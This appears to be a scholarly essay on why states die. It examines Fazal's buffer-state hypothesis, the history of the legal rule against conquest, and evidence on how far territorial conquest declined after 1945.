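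Fazal then used a Cox model to estimate how a state's yearly risk of death varied with buffer status, alliances, military power and whether the year fell before or after 1945. She measured power with the Correlates of War Project's index of national capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. She focused on violent deaths and repeated the analysis for all state deaths.

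In the notes, buffer states have a hazard ratio of about 2.4 for violent deaths and about 3.1 for all deaths. The notes are the only source for these figures, but Fazal confirms in the abstract that buffers were "significantly more likely to die" and that the link between power and survival was "tenuous".

The higher ratio for all deaths implies that buffers were also more likely to end by union or dissolution. According to the notes, Fazal held that geography affected whether a state died, and that only the manner of death, peaceful or violent, varied. The south German states, for example, lay between Prussia and France and joined the German Empire in 1871, during a war between the two. Nobody conquered them in that war, but their choices were limited.

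### What a ratio of 2.4 means

A modest difference in yearly risk becomes large over a century. Suppose an ordinary state has a 0.5 percent chance of dying in any year, and a buffer has a 1.2 percent chance, which is 2.4 times as high. The probability of dying within a hundred years is

- 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, for the ordinary state;
- 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70 percent, for the buffer.

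Over the century, the buffer state is only about 1.8 times as likely to die as the non-buffer, because a state can die only once and its probability of dying cannot exceed 100 percent.

Buffer states died at a higher rate, but they may still have been a minority of the states that died. If buffers accounted for 18 percent of all state-years and died at 2.4 times the rate of other states, they would make up about 12 of the 35 violent deaths in Fazal's article. They would make up half only if they accounted for about 29 percent of state-years. Location between rivals could therefore be the best single predictor of death even if most deaths had other causes.

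Thirty-five deaths are also too few to estimate a ratio precisely. In the invented case of 12 buffers and 23 other states, a standard rough calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 4.8. The data would be compatible with a risk for buffers that was slightly higher than for other states or nearly five times as high. If Fazal reclassified three of the 12 as non-buffers, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, and the interval would include 1, which means no difference in risk.

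Many of the deaths were not independent of one another. Germany overran the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg in a single campaign in May 1940, so counting them as three separate tests of a theory exaggerates the evidence. Fazal's main results held when she excluded the deaths of the Second World War, according to the notes, and also when she counted Cold War Europe as a buffer zone. These checks make it less likely that one war or one coding decision produced the result, but the sample is still small.

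The coding of rivalries also relies on hindsight, because two states qualify as lasting rivals only after decades of disputes. Governments in the early years did not know that the rivalry would last. A crisis in which a buffer dies can itself count as one of these disputes and help its neighbours qualify. The method also misses short, intense rivalries. According to the notes, Fazal tried other codings and got similar sets of buffers, which limits the likely effect of these problems.

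The best additional evidence is Lemke's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States*, which supports the buffer hypothesis with data that include territorial contenders. It also reports that buffers were more likely to lose their wars. Fazal's account is about why rivals attack buffers, but buffers may also be harder to defend, for example because their armies have to watch two borders.

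### Territorial disputes

States may instead die because their neighbours want particular pieces of their land. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted state death, and they argue that such disputes raise the stakes of a conflict. They meant to add disputes to Fazal's account, but the finding could also undermine it. Suppose two large states quarrel over a region that includes a small country. The quarrel makes them rivals, which makes the small country a buffer by definition, and it also gives them a reason to conquer the country. Buffers would then die more often even if neither rival feared that the other would take them first.

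Lemke tested this possibility and found no support for it. His result counts in Fazal's favour, but it may not settle the question for recognized states. Every territorial contender holds disputed land, so such disputes may do little to distinguish the contenders that died from those that survived.

Territorial disputes have their own weakness as an explanation. A government that has already decided on conquest will often announce a claim first to justify the invasion. In such cases, the dispute predicts the conquest because it is an early stage of it. A state's location between two rivals is less open to this objection, since the state has usually been in that position long before anyone plans an invasion.

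Some deaths still fit the territorial explanation better. Iraqi governments had claimed Kuwait for decades before Iraq invaded in 1990, and Iraq had no reason to think that another power was about to take the country. Both explanations can also apply to the same case, because a long-standing claim gives one rival a motive to seize a buffer and gives the other good reason to fear that it will.

### Why power and alliances mattered so little

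Many theorists of international relations would expect a state's own behaviour to determine whether it survives. In neorealism, which explains state behaviour mainly by the distribution of power, states that build up their strength and find allies should outlast those that do neither. Fazal tested both expectations and found no clear effect of power or alliances on violent death. Among buffer states, greater power slightly reduced the overall risk of death, but not the risk of violent death.

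Military strength may have done little to protect buffer states because most could never have matched their neighbours. A small country that doubles its army is still far weaker than the great powers on either side. Great powers can also die, because they fight the largest wars. Germany and Japan were among the strongest states in the world in 1940, and both lost their independence for several years after their defeat in 1945. Such deaths weaken any statistical link between strength and survival.

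In the model by Doğan and colleagues, the centre's ability to repel an attack also has no effect on whether its neighbours attack it. This is because an attacker in the model unrealistically loses nothing if it fails, so even a small chance of success makes attacking worthwhile. Real invaders lose soldiers and equipment when they fail, so a buffer that can inflict heavy losses should have some chance of deterring them. Doğan and colleagues summarize Fazal's work as showing that weaker states are more likely to die, which is hard to reconcile with her description of the link as tenuous.

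The finding on alliances may reflect which states seek them. States that feel threatened have the strongest reason to look for allies, so states with alliances may have been in greater danger to begin with. Alliances could therefore save some states and still appear useless in the data. Fazal recognized this difficulty in her hypotheses and treated the net effect as uncertain.

Finding no clear effect in a sample of 35 deaths is weak evidence that there was no effect. The sample also leaves out many of the weakest states of the nineteenth century. If conquerors destroyed them because they were weak, including them would strengthen the link between power and survival. But Lemke's larger sample shows no such link either, so the omission probably doesn't fully explain the null result.

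### Poland and Korea

Fazal used the partitions of Poland as her main historical case. Poland died before 1816, so it is not part of the statistical evidence, but its history shows how rivals might behave when each is watching the others' gains. By the 1760s the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. It was large but badly defended, and a single deputy could block the work of its parliament.

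Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire after 1768 made Austria fear Russian gains in the Balkans. Austria had meanwhile occupied a small Polish border district. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers would take Polish land, so that none gained an advantage over the others. They carried it out in 1772, and Poland lost nearly a third of its territory.

The Poles then did much of what neorealists would recommend. They enlarged the army, signed an alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that strengthened the government and ended the power of a single deputy to veto legislation. Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help its ally, and in 1793 both took more Polish territory. After a Polish uprising in 1794, Austria joined them in dividing the rest, and by the end of 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state.

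Polish weakness made the partitions possible, but it does not explain their timing very well. Poland had been weak for decades before 1772, and the later partitions came after it had begun to recover. The case also departs from Fazal's argument in one respect, because Catherine the Great had little interest in a neutral buffer. She had great influence over the whole of Poland before the partitions and would probably have preferred to keep it as a client. Fear of one another's gains better explains why the three powers insisted on taking shares together than why Russia was interfering in Poland to begin with.

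Korea lay between two rivals, China and Japan. Japan defeated China in 1895 and forced it to recognize Korean independence, which ended the Korean kingdom's traditional subordination to the Chinese emperor. Russia then became Japan's main rival for control of Korea. In 1898 Russia and Japan promised to respect Korea's independence and not to interfere in its internal affairs, but neither trusted the other to keep out.

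By 1903 Japan was offering to recognize Russia's special position in Manchuria in return for a free hand in Korea. Russia wanted a neutral zone in the north of the peninsula. The talks failed, and in February 1904 Japan went to war and landed troops in Korea, which had declared its neutrality a few weeks earlier.

Japan won the war, took over Korea's foreign relations in November 1905 and annexed the country in August 1910. Under Fazal's definition, Korea died in 1905, and the annexation only formalised the loss. Her argument accounts well for the failure of the promises of 1898 and for Japan's decision to strike first. It explains the annexation less well, because by 1910 Russia had accepted Japanese control and no other state was trying to take Korea. Japan was free to do as it liked, and Korea's position was closer to that of a state with only one powerful neighbour.

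### Buffers that survived

Even at the risk in the worked example, about three buffers in ten would survive a century. In her 2007 book, Fazal argues that buffers are likely to die except in rare cases where something limits the neighbours' resources or changes their incentives. Uruguay is probably one of these exceptions. Brazil and Argentina fought over it from 1825 to 1828, and neither could win outright. Britain, which wanted River Plate trade to resume, helped broker a treaty that made Uruguay independent.

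Argentina and Brazil continued to intervene in Uruguay's civil wars, sometimes with troops, but neither absorbed it. Their exhaustion in 1828 limited what they could do, and Britain's interest in the Río de la Plata gave them a reason not to try annexing it again. Uruguay is absent from the Correlates of War list until 1882, so the statistics omit more than fifty years in which a buffer survived. Leaving out such survivors makes buffers look more vulnerable than they were.

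Belgium shows how an outside power can make restraint more credible. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a treaty with each of them, promising to help defend Belgium if the other invaded. Neither invaded. In terms of the game, the treaties reduced the payoff for seizing Belgium and gave each rival less reason to expect the other to try. Germany still invaded in 1914 and occupied most of the country, even though Britain entered the war. Because the Belgian army fought on, Belgium does not count as a state death until Germany conquered it in 1940.

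In *Buffer zones*, Menon and Snyder (2017) use historical cases to examine when buffer zones stabilize a region and when they fail. They note that the US State Department credits the Austrian State Treaty of 1955 with creating a buffer zone between East and West. Soviet and Western troops left Austria under the treaty, and Austria declared itself permanently neutral. Each side could verify the other's withdrawal much more easily than a promise about future intentions.

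### Rivals that were not neighbours

Fazal counted the Dominican Republic, which the United States occupied in 1916, as a non-buffer in her main analysis because it did not lie between two rivals on a map. She still used it as a case study because she thought rivalry had contributed to its death. American officials worried that Germany might use unpaid Dominican debts to gain a naval foothold in the Caribbean.

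The United States increased its control over the Dominican Republic in stages. In December 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt claimed a right to intervene in Latin American countries that failed to meet their obligations, partly to keep European powers from doing so. American officials took charge of Dominican customs revenue in 1905 and used much of it to repay foreign creditors. Marines landed in 1916 during a political crisis, and by the end of the year an American naval officer was governing the country.

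This history resembles the race Fazal describes, with the United States acting early to keep a rival out. But disorder and debt would have given Washington reasons to intervene even without Germany. By 1916, Germany was at war and under a British naval blockade, and was in no position to occupy a Caribbean island. American officials may still have feared what it would do after the war.

Counting the Dominican Republic as a non-buffer works against Fazal's hypothesis, which makes the statistical result a little more convincing. Using it as a case study risks favoring the hypothesis, because if any country can become a buffer once officials somewhere express fear of a rival, the theory can explain almost every conquest after the fact. Defining buffers by rules about borders and oceans is crude, but it prevents this kind of after-the-fact classification.

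Fazal again used "buffer" in a less strictly geographical sense when she told E-International Relations in 2014 that Ukraine could "in some ways" be seen as a buffer between Russia and NATO, the American-led alliance. She noted that the protests there had begun over whether Ukraine would ally itself economically with Russia or with the West. The comparison fits Russia's fear of losing influence in Ukraine, but NATO was not preparing to conquer the country, and the two sides were competing over which of them it would join. Fazal's statistics cover states that lay between two rivals on land, so they are much weaker evidence for claims about countries caught between alliances, or between the United States and China in AI.

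## The rule against taking territory by force

Great powers' guarantees to Belgium in 1839 and Korea in 1898 each covered one country. After the First World War, governments began to write a general rule that no state may take another's land by force. *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher 2001) defines it as "the proscription that force should not be used to alter interstate boundaries". States may still change their borders by agreement, as the two Germanys did in 1990. The rule does not cover attacks that take no land, such as bombing a neighbour, though these break other rules.

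Some treaties go further than banning the seizure of territory by force. *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (Hensel and Frederick 2017) distinguishes a ban on violent transfers of territory, which began with the League of Nations, from a general duty to respect other states' territorial integrity, which became common from the mid-1960s. The paper describes the general duty as a ban on any transfer at all, but the treaty it gives as an example does not go that far. That treaty forbids a group of South-East Asian states to threaten one another's territorial integrity, and a freely negotiated transfer is not a threat.

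### Related principles

The principle of non-intervention is broader than the rule against taking territory by force. It forbids states from coercing one another over matters that each has a right to decide for itself, such as its form of government. The Soviet Union violated the principle in Hungary in 1956 without changing Hungary's borders.

Self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political future, often supports the rule against taking territory by force, since conquerors rarely consult the inhabitants. When Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, many critics accepted that France had started the war but objected that the population had no say. But states can also use self-determination to argue for moving a border by force. When India seized Goa in 1961, its delegate told the UN Security Council that Portugal had held the territory illegally ever since conquering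 it, so India could not be committing aggression.

Under *uti possidetis* (Latin for "as you possess"), the administrative lines of a former empire become international borders on the day a new state gains independence. The territorial integrity norm then forbids moving those borders by force. Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region, lay inside Soviet Azerbaijan and so became part of independent Azerbaijan. By 1994 Armenian forces controlled it, so under this principle they were holding foreign territory. If Soviet officials had assigned the region to Armenia in the 1920s, Azerbaijani forces there would have been the ones on foreign territory.

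### The right of conquest

For centuries, many European lawyers recognized a right of conquest. Drawing on work by Sharon Korman, Goettlich (2025) explains in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* that this was only a right to govern land that a state had already taken, whether or not the war had been lawful. It did not permit states to attack, although some modern accounts describe it that way. Similarly, under some systems of property law, a person who squats on land for long enough becomes its owner, even though they had no right to occupy it.

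Defenders of the right of conquest thought it helped to end wars. If ownership of territory depended on which side had the better moral case, the loser could reopen the dispute at any time, and the winner would have less reason to make peace. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) recounts a similar argument about peace treaties by the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui. He wrote that if a state could not trust its enemy to keep a treaty, it could be safe only by destroying that enemy completely.

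According to a survey that Goettlich cites, British and American jurists agreed that the right of conquest existed, those of continental Europe were evenly divided, and South Americans almost unanimously rejected it. Modern scholars also disagree about how the law applied to particular conquests. Rasmussen writes that the legality of the partitions of Poland "was not in question", while Goettlich quotes an English jurist who wrote in 1854 that great jurists of all countries had condemned them. Both may be partly right, since a lawyer who believed in the right of conquest could condemn the seizure of Poland and still accept that Russia, Prussia and Austria now owned it.

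### From the League Covenant to the UN Charter

The first general treaty against taking territory was the Covenant of the League of Nations, which took effect in January 1920. In Article 10, members undertook to "respect and preserve" one another's territorial integrity and political independence against external aggression. This meant they had to help defend one another's territory as well as not attack it themselves. The duty to help was weak because the League's Council could only advise members on how to carry it out, and most of the Council's decisions had to be unanimous.

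The Covenant also left some wars lawful. Members had to submit a serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, then wait three months after the decision before going to war. If the Council members outside the dispute could not agree on a report, each state kept the right to take whatever action it thought necessary. Lawyers disagreed about whether the winner of a lawful war could keep the land it took.

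The *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928) went further. It is better known as the Kellogg-Briand Pact, after the American Secretary of State and the French foreign minister who negotiated it. The fifteen original parties, which included Germany, Italy and Japan, condemned war as a way of settling disputes and renounced it "as an instrument of national policy". Sixty-two countries eventually ratified the pact, according to Rasmussen. Governments understood that they could still defend themselves, but they did not define self-defence or provide a way to enforce the pact. The drafters had also dropped a clause against annexation, so the pact did not settle who would own land seized in breach of it.

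Japan's army began to occupy Manchuria in September 1931. In January 1932 Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, responded by announcing that the United States would not recognize any change Japan made by violating the pact. Goettlich notes that Stimson originally aimed to enforce the Open Door Policy, which was supposed to protect foreign trade with China. In March the League's Assembly declared that all members had a duty not to recognize such changes. Latin American diplomats had promoted nonrecognition for decades. At a conference of American states in 1889–90, every delegation except that of the United States had supported a declaration against recognizing conquest.

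Under the right of conquest, holding land gave a state ownership of it. When other governments refuse to recognize a conquest, they go on treating the land as the property of the state that lost it, even if the conqueror holds it for fifty years. Their courts can refuse to apply the conqueror's decrees, and their banks can refuse to hand over the conquered state's deposits. After the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states, the United States froze their assets and continued to deal with their diplomats for half a century.

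Refusing to recognize a conquest does not force the conqueror to leave. Manchukuo, the state that Japan set up in Manchuria, lasted until Soviet forces overran it in August 1945. Governments can also drop their refusal, as Britain and France did in 1938 when they recognized Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, partly in the hope of keeping Mussolini from allying with Hitler.

The UN Charter of 1945 replaced the ban on war with a ban on force. This closed a loophole for undeclared wars, such as Japan's in Manchuria. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", including states outside the UN. The exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action that the Security Council authorizes.

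The Charter did not say whether a state that fought lawfully in self-defence could keep territory it captured. The British lawyer Robert Jennings wrote in 1946 that the Allies could lawfully have annexed the whole of Germany. The Soviet Union and Poland took over its eastern provinces. Two drafts by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, prohibited annexation only where a state had used illegal means.

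### Inherited borders and the 1970 Declaration

Newly independent states had a strong interest in a stricter rule. In Cairo in July 1964, members of the Organization of African Unity pledged to respect the borders they had at independence. Colonial officials had drawn many of these borders with little regard for the people who lived there, but reopening one would have invited claims against the others. Kenya's delegate repeated this argument at the Security Council in February 2022, saying that Africans would still be fighting if they had insisted on ethnically uniform states. Somalia and Morocco, which both claimed land from their neighbours, objected to the pledge.

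A ban on force cannot work well unless states agree where the borders are. Through the Cairo pledge, most African states agreed on their borders, but this meant keeping many that nobody there had chosen.

In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Friendly Relations, which settled the question the Charter had left open. The Declaration bars states from acquiring another state's territory by the threat or use of force, with no exception for a state that fought lawfully. Former colonies wanted an absolute ban because the great powers have so much influence over which wars count as lawful. Israel, for example, captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 in a war it describes as self-defence. Under the Declaration, Israel may not annex them even if that description is correct.

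The former colonies also wanted a stronger duty of non-recognition, but the Declaration only forbids states from recognizing a conquest "as legal". Syria's delegate objected that governments could then keep dealing with the conqueror as the power in control. A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, but no state voted against this one, and the International Court of Justice has repeatedly cited it.

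### Treaties that states sign under threat

Before the twentieth century, a peace treaty was valid even if the loser had signed it under threat of force. Korea in 1905 and Morocco in 1912 still signed away control of their foreign relations while foreign troops were in their capitals. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a treaty is void if a state obtains it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles.

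Rasmussen traces this rule to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, Stimson's policy on Manchuria and Hitler's territorial gains in 1938. Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland that year without a battle, under the Munich Agreement. If such agreements were binding, an aggressor could gain legal title to land just by threatening the state that held it.

The drafters disagreed about whether a coerced treaty should be void from the start or merely give the victim a right to cancel it. They decided to make it void. A right to cancel would be of little use to a country if the attacker still threatened its government or had replaced it.

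Article 52 applies only to armed force. The Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted it to cover economic and political pressure too, but the industrialized democracies objected, and the conference adopted only a non-binding declaration against such pressure. The article does not protect an aggressor from terms that follow from a lawful response to its attack. Rasmussen argues that the Security Council can also approve a coerced settlement afterwards but cannot validate a forcible annexation. On this view, the ban on annexation is one of the few peremptory rules that override all other international law. That status is less certain than Rasmussen suggests, because the International Law Commission's 2022 list of such rules includes the ban on aggression but does not name annexation separately.

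Other states must not recognize or assist a seizure of territory. The law professor MJ Durkee explained these duties in WashU's *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory* in January 2026, when President Donald Trump was considering a takeover of Greenland. The Security Council is supposed to enforce the rule, but each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself.

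### Did lawful conquest end in 1928?

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the Kellogg-Briand Pact replaced an "Old World Order" with a new one. In the old order, war was a legal way to enforce a claim, much as a lawsuit is within a country. The winner could therefore keep what it took, and the loser was bound by the peace treaty it signed. The Carnegie Council's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* gives the example of President James K. Polk, who in 1846 presented war against Mexico as a lawful and proper response to American grievances. In the treaty that ended the war, Mexico ceded about half its territory, and the United States became the legal owner.

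According to Just Security's summary, Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the pact created a legal order in which war was no longer a legitimate way to right a wrong. They do not claim that it ended war. Their main evidence is a steep fall in conquests, which had averaged one every ten months between 1816 and 1928, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XXI 15*.

A critical review in Reviews in History questions whether the pact had such a profound effect, and argues that conquest was less dominant in the old order than Hathaway and Shapiro suggest. The pact's text also gives some reason for doubt, since it does not mention territory. Stimson's use of the pact as the basis for non-recognition supports Hathaway and Shapiro's case. But the League's members had already promised to respect one another's territory in 1919, and the absolute ban on annexation came only in 1970.

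Goettlich objects that law already restrained conquest in the nineteenth century, though very selectively. Between 1815 and 1914, European states conquered much of Africa and Asia but took no territory from one another's established colonies. Goettlich calls this an "etiquette of thieves". In a list compiled by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti, colonial competition was a cause of 4 of the 29 wars between European powers from 1715 to 1814, and none of the 18 from 1815 to 1914.

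These numbers are too small to prove much. If each of the 18 later wars had been as likely to be about colonies as the earlier ones, there would still be a 7 percent chance that none were. But Holsti's list omits some colonial fighting in the eighteenth century, and by 1914 European empires bordered one another across most of Africa and much of Asia. They had many more opportunities to fight over colonies than the list implies.

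Goettlich attributes the restraint partly to general rules of European law. After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers opposed territorial changes they had not jointly agreed to, and by the 1840s an established principle barred states from carrying out hostile acts inside another's borders. Within Europe, nationalism gave governments a respectable reason to break these rules, as when Italians fought Austria for the lands that became part of Italy. Europeans did not think Africans and Asians formed nations, so they had no comparable reason to move a colonial border. Many colonial officials also believed they shared a mission to "civilize" their subjects, and some feared that a war among Europeans would encourage revolt.

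States that Europeans did not regard as civilized had little protection. The great powers committed themselves to the territorial integrity of the Ottoman Empire in 1856, but Italy seized its Libyan provinces in 1911. Fazal found that countries without European embassies were more likely to die, which fits this pattern.

Goettlich finds no colonial conquest, but counts only the European powers. The United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898, and Japan took southern Sakhalin from Russia in 1905.

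### The Fashoda incident

Britain and France came closest to war over colonies in 1898 at Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile in what is now South Sudan. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand arrived in July with a small French expedition and claimed the area. In September General Herbert Kitchener reached Fashoda with a much larger Anglo-Egyptian force. He had just defeated the army of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of Sudan since the 1880s.

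Britain claimed the land by right of conquest, but only against the Mahdists. To counter France's claim, it had to show that the land had never been available to take, so it arranged for Egypt to declare that it had never given up its old claim to Sudan. France replied that Marchand had effectively occupied the area, and that his mission was part of one begun before Britain warned France in 1895 to stay out of the Nile valley. Both governments thus accepted that conquering Africans could give them title to land, while denying that they were taking anything from each other.

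The officers at Fashoda were polite. Marchand allowed Kitchener to raise an Egyptian flag at the southern end of the post, and Kitchener suggested a whisky and soda. But the British government refused to negotiate until the French left, and one British newspaper compared Marchand to a trespasser in a back garden. France ordered him to withdraw in November, and the two governments agreed on a boundary the following March.

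Fashoda is evidence of which arguments the British and French governments considered acceptable, but it does not show that law prevented a war. Goettlich acknowledges that there was no agreed border to respect and that France gave way because it was unprepared to fight.

Goettlich's other main case, the Panjdeh crisis of 1885, is somewhat better evidence of restraint. Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh, in a border area that Afghanistan claimed and Britain had promised to defend. Britain nearly went to war, but a joint boundary commission continued its work, and Russia gave up other land in exchange for Panjdeh. Still, the Afghans lost the place that Russian troops had attacked.

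The etiquette broke down in the First World War. In 1914 the main newspaper in British East Africa called for the colonies to stay neutral, and Belgium at first ordered its forces not to attack the German colonies around the Congo. The British government opposed neutrality, the fighting spread to Africa, and by 1919 Germany had lost all its colonies.

Goettlich's subject is partly different from Hathaway and Shapiro's. Goettlich shows that nineteenth-century governments usually felt they had to justify taking land, and that they left one another's colonies alone. Hathaway and Shapiro are more concerned with what happened afterwards, when the law generally accepted the state that had taken the land as its new owner. That part of the law did begin to change after 1928. Goettlich's evidence does not contradict this, but it does make it hard to believe that restraint began with the pact. The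 rule also came to protect far more countries than it had in 1914, and governments in Latin America, Africa and Asia did much to extend it.

### Occupation and regime change without annexation

Fazal counts the American occupation of Iraq in 2003 as a violent state death, but the occupation did not violate the territorial integrity norm as Zacher defines it. A state can therefore die violently even when every government obeys the norm.

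International law prohibits more than taking territory by force. The UN Charter protects political independence as well as territory, and Goettlich cites legal scholarship that interprets territorial integrity itself as protection against all sorts of outside intervention. Goettlich argues that treating annexation as a separate and worse offence helped the United States present its invasion of Iraq as legitimate.

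In practice, governments that occupy a country or impose a new regime on it often face weaker consequences than those that annex land. An occupier must generally respect the country's existing laws, but no rule sets a deadline for it to leave. Other governments often eventually deal with a regime that foreign troops have installed, as they did with Hungary's after 1956. Cambodia was an exception, because the government that Vietnam overthrew in 1979 kept the country's UN seat for about a decade. Governments usually find it harder to agree not to deal with an installed regime than to agree not to recognize an annexation. A new border is plain to see, but an invader that installs a regime can claim that a local government invited it, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary.

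A conqueror can also avoid formal annexation by setting up a new state, as Japan did in Manchuria. Turkish troops occupied northern Cyprus in 1974, and a republic recognized only by Turkey declared independence there in 1983. A long occupation may amount to annexation without any declaration. Brunk and Hakimi (2024) report in *The Prohibition of Annexations and the World on the Brink* that in July 2024 the International Court of Justice found that Israel had acted unlawfully to annex Palestinian territory, although Israel had never formally declared most of that territory its own.

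The ban on annexation is harder to apply to regime change, because the invader may not want any land. Goettlich cites Fazal's argument that the ban has even encouraged the United States and other countries to replace foreign governments.

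## How much conquest declined after 1945

The claim that conquest declined after 1945 can mean that fewer states died by it, that armies seized pieces of territory less often, or that they took less land in total. One of these measures can fall without the others. When Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990, it ended a state of about 18,000 square kilometres. Western Sahara, which Morocco and Mauritania invaded in 1975, is about fifteen times as large, but no recognized state died there. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 without ending any state, and lost them ten weeks later.

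The conquest of whole states almost stopped after 1945, but seizures of small pieces of land declined much less, and by one count they were as frequent as before.

### Conflicts that moved borders

Zacher counted interstate conflicts over territory from 1648 to 2000 and how many of them redistributed territory. Goettlich reproduces the counts, and dividing them gives the last two columns below.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that moved territory | Share | Redistributions per year |
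|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 0.23 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.24 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 0.57 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.22 |

At least four in five territorial conflicts up to 1945 resulted in territory changing hands, compared with three in ten afterward, a difference much too large to be due to chance. But conflicts also became more frequent, rising from about one every four years between 1815 and 1917 to nearly three times that rate after 1945. As a result, territory changed hands slightly more often in the second half of the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. The rate fell steeply only in comparison with 1918–1945, when Germany, Italy and Japan were all expanding.

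The number of states grew over the same period, which gave governments many more borders to fight over. The Correlates of War list has an average of roughly 35 states per year from 1815 to 1917, 65 from 1918 to 1945, and 130 from 1946 to 2000. There were about 5.5 redistributions per 1,000 state-years from 1815 to 1917, 8.8 from 1918 to 1945, and 1.7 from 1946 to 2000. The rate after 1945 was thus about 70 percent lower than in the nineteenth century and 80 percent lower than in 1918–1945. Conflicts per state fell much less, from about 6.9 per 1,000 state-years in the nineteenth century to 5.6 after 1945.

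The size of the decline depends on the list of states used to calculate the rate. Zacher's 20 redistributions cannot include most of the colonial conquests that ended states on Butcher and Griffiths's much longer list. Dividing the redistributions by the number of states on that list would be misleading, because it would count the conquered states but omit their conquests. The nineteenth-century rate would then appear no higher than the post-war one.

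A fall of about 70 percent since the nineteenth century is a reasonable reading of Zacher's figures. A border conflict needs two sides, so one could also divide by pairs of states. There are 595 possible pairs among 35 states and 8,385 among 130, which gives a fall of more than 90 percent. This exaggerates the decline, because most of the new pairs, such as Bolivia and Laos, are too far apart to fight over land. Pairs of neighbours would be a better measure, and their number grows roughly in line with the number of states. (On a flat map, *n* countries without detached pieces can form at most 3*n* − 6 neighbouring pairs.) Dividing by neighbouring pairs would therefore give a similar result to dividing by states.

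The fall in the share of conflicts that redistributed territory is less reliable. Historians are more likely to have recorded an eighteenth-century war that changed a border than a skirmish that changed nothing, whereas newspapers and the United Nations have documented even minor clashes since 1945. If Zacher's sources missed 20 conflicts between 1815 and 1917 that redistributed no territory, the true share for that period would be 44 percent instead of 80, but the number of redistributions would be the same.

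### How much land, and how many people

Zacher's table gives the same weight to a war that moves a border by a few kilometres and one that annexes a whole country. Measuring the land and population transferred avoids this problem. The main source is Correlates of War's *Territorial Change (v6)*, which records peaceful and violent transfers of territory between 1816 and 2018. Only one party to a transfer has to be on the project's list of states, so the data can include colonial conquests that a count of interstate wars leaves out.

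In October 2022 The Economist used Correlates of War data to estimate how many people had come under new rulers through conquest. The figure was perhaps 1 percent of the world's population in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. In the 40 years before the article, excluding Ukraine, it was fewer than 100,000 people, or about 0.001 percent. Nearly all of them lived in areas that changed hands during the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

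The estimate leaves out Ukraine, the largest case. Crimea had more than two million inhabitants when Russia seized it in 2014, according to political scientist Dan Altman's *The Future of Conquest* (2021). The estimate must also leave out Kuwait, which had about two million people when Iraq invaded, presumably because the conquest did not last. Adding Crimea and Kuwait brings the total to around four million people, or roughly 0.015 percent of the world's population per decade. Russia's gains in 2022 would add several million more. Even so, conquest has not come near 1 percent of today's world population, or about 80 million people, in any recent decade. Part of this decline reflects the end of colonial expansion, which continued for much of the earlier period.

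The area taken has also fallen sharply. The Economist found no large conquest between the late 1970s and the seizure of Crimea. But area is an erratic measure because a few large, thinly populated places dominate it. Western Sahara is almost nine times the size of Belgium, but it had about a hundredth as many people when Morocco and Mauritania invaded as Belgium had when Germany conquered it in 1940. The total also depends on whether researchers subtract land that the conqueror later returns. For example, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and had returned it by 1982. Sinai covers about 60,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of Crimea.

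### Altman's count of seizures

Altman has done the most to show how many small seizures of territory other researchers missed. Lists of wars omit most of them because the Correlates of War Project counts a conflict between states as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, and a landing on an undefended island may cause none. Lists of territorial changes can omit a seizure that the victim quickly reverses. Altman compiled his own data on attempts to take territory since 1918, including those that involved little or no violence.

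Altman has published three main versions of the count. The first, a 2017 article, covers seizures of parts of states and excludes attempts to conquer whole ones. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that the 2017 article lists 112 "land grabs" between 1918 and 2016. Of these, 84 are distinct cases. The other 28 are victims' immediate attempts to retake what they had lost, which Altman counted separately.

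The second version also covers attempts to conquer whole states. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) finds that these declined sharply, while attempts to take parts of states "remained far more common than previously recognized". Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 2024 and contains 175 attempts of both kinds, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement from the Dickey Center, the Dartmouth College research centre where he once worked. The book covers more years and more kinds of attempt than the first article, so its larger total does not mean that conquest has increased.

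In the 2017 figures, 30 of the 112 land grabs took place from 1918 to 1944 and 82 from 1945 on, or about 1.1 a year in both periods. There were more than twice as many states in an average year after 1945, so the rate of these small seizures fell by about half, from about 17 to about 8 per 1,000 state-years. This was a much smaller decline than in the conquest of whole states.

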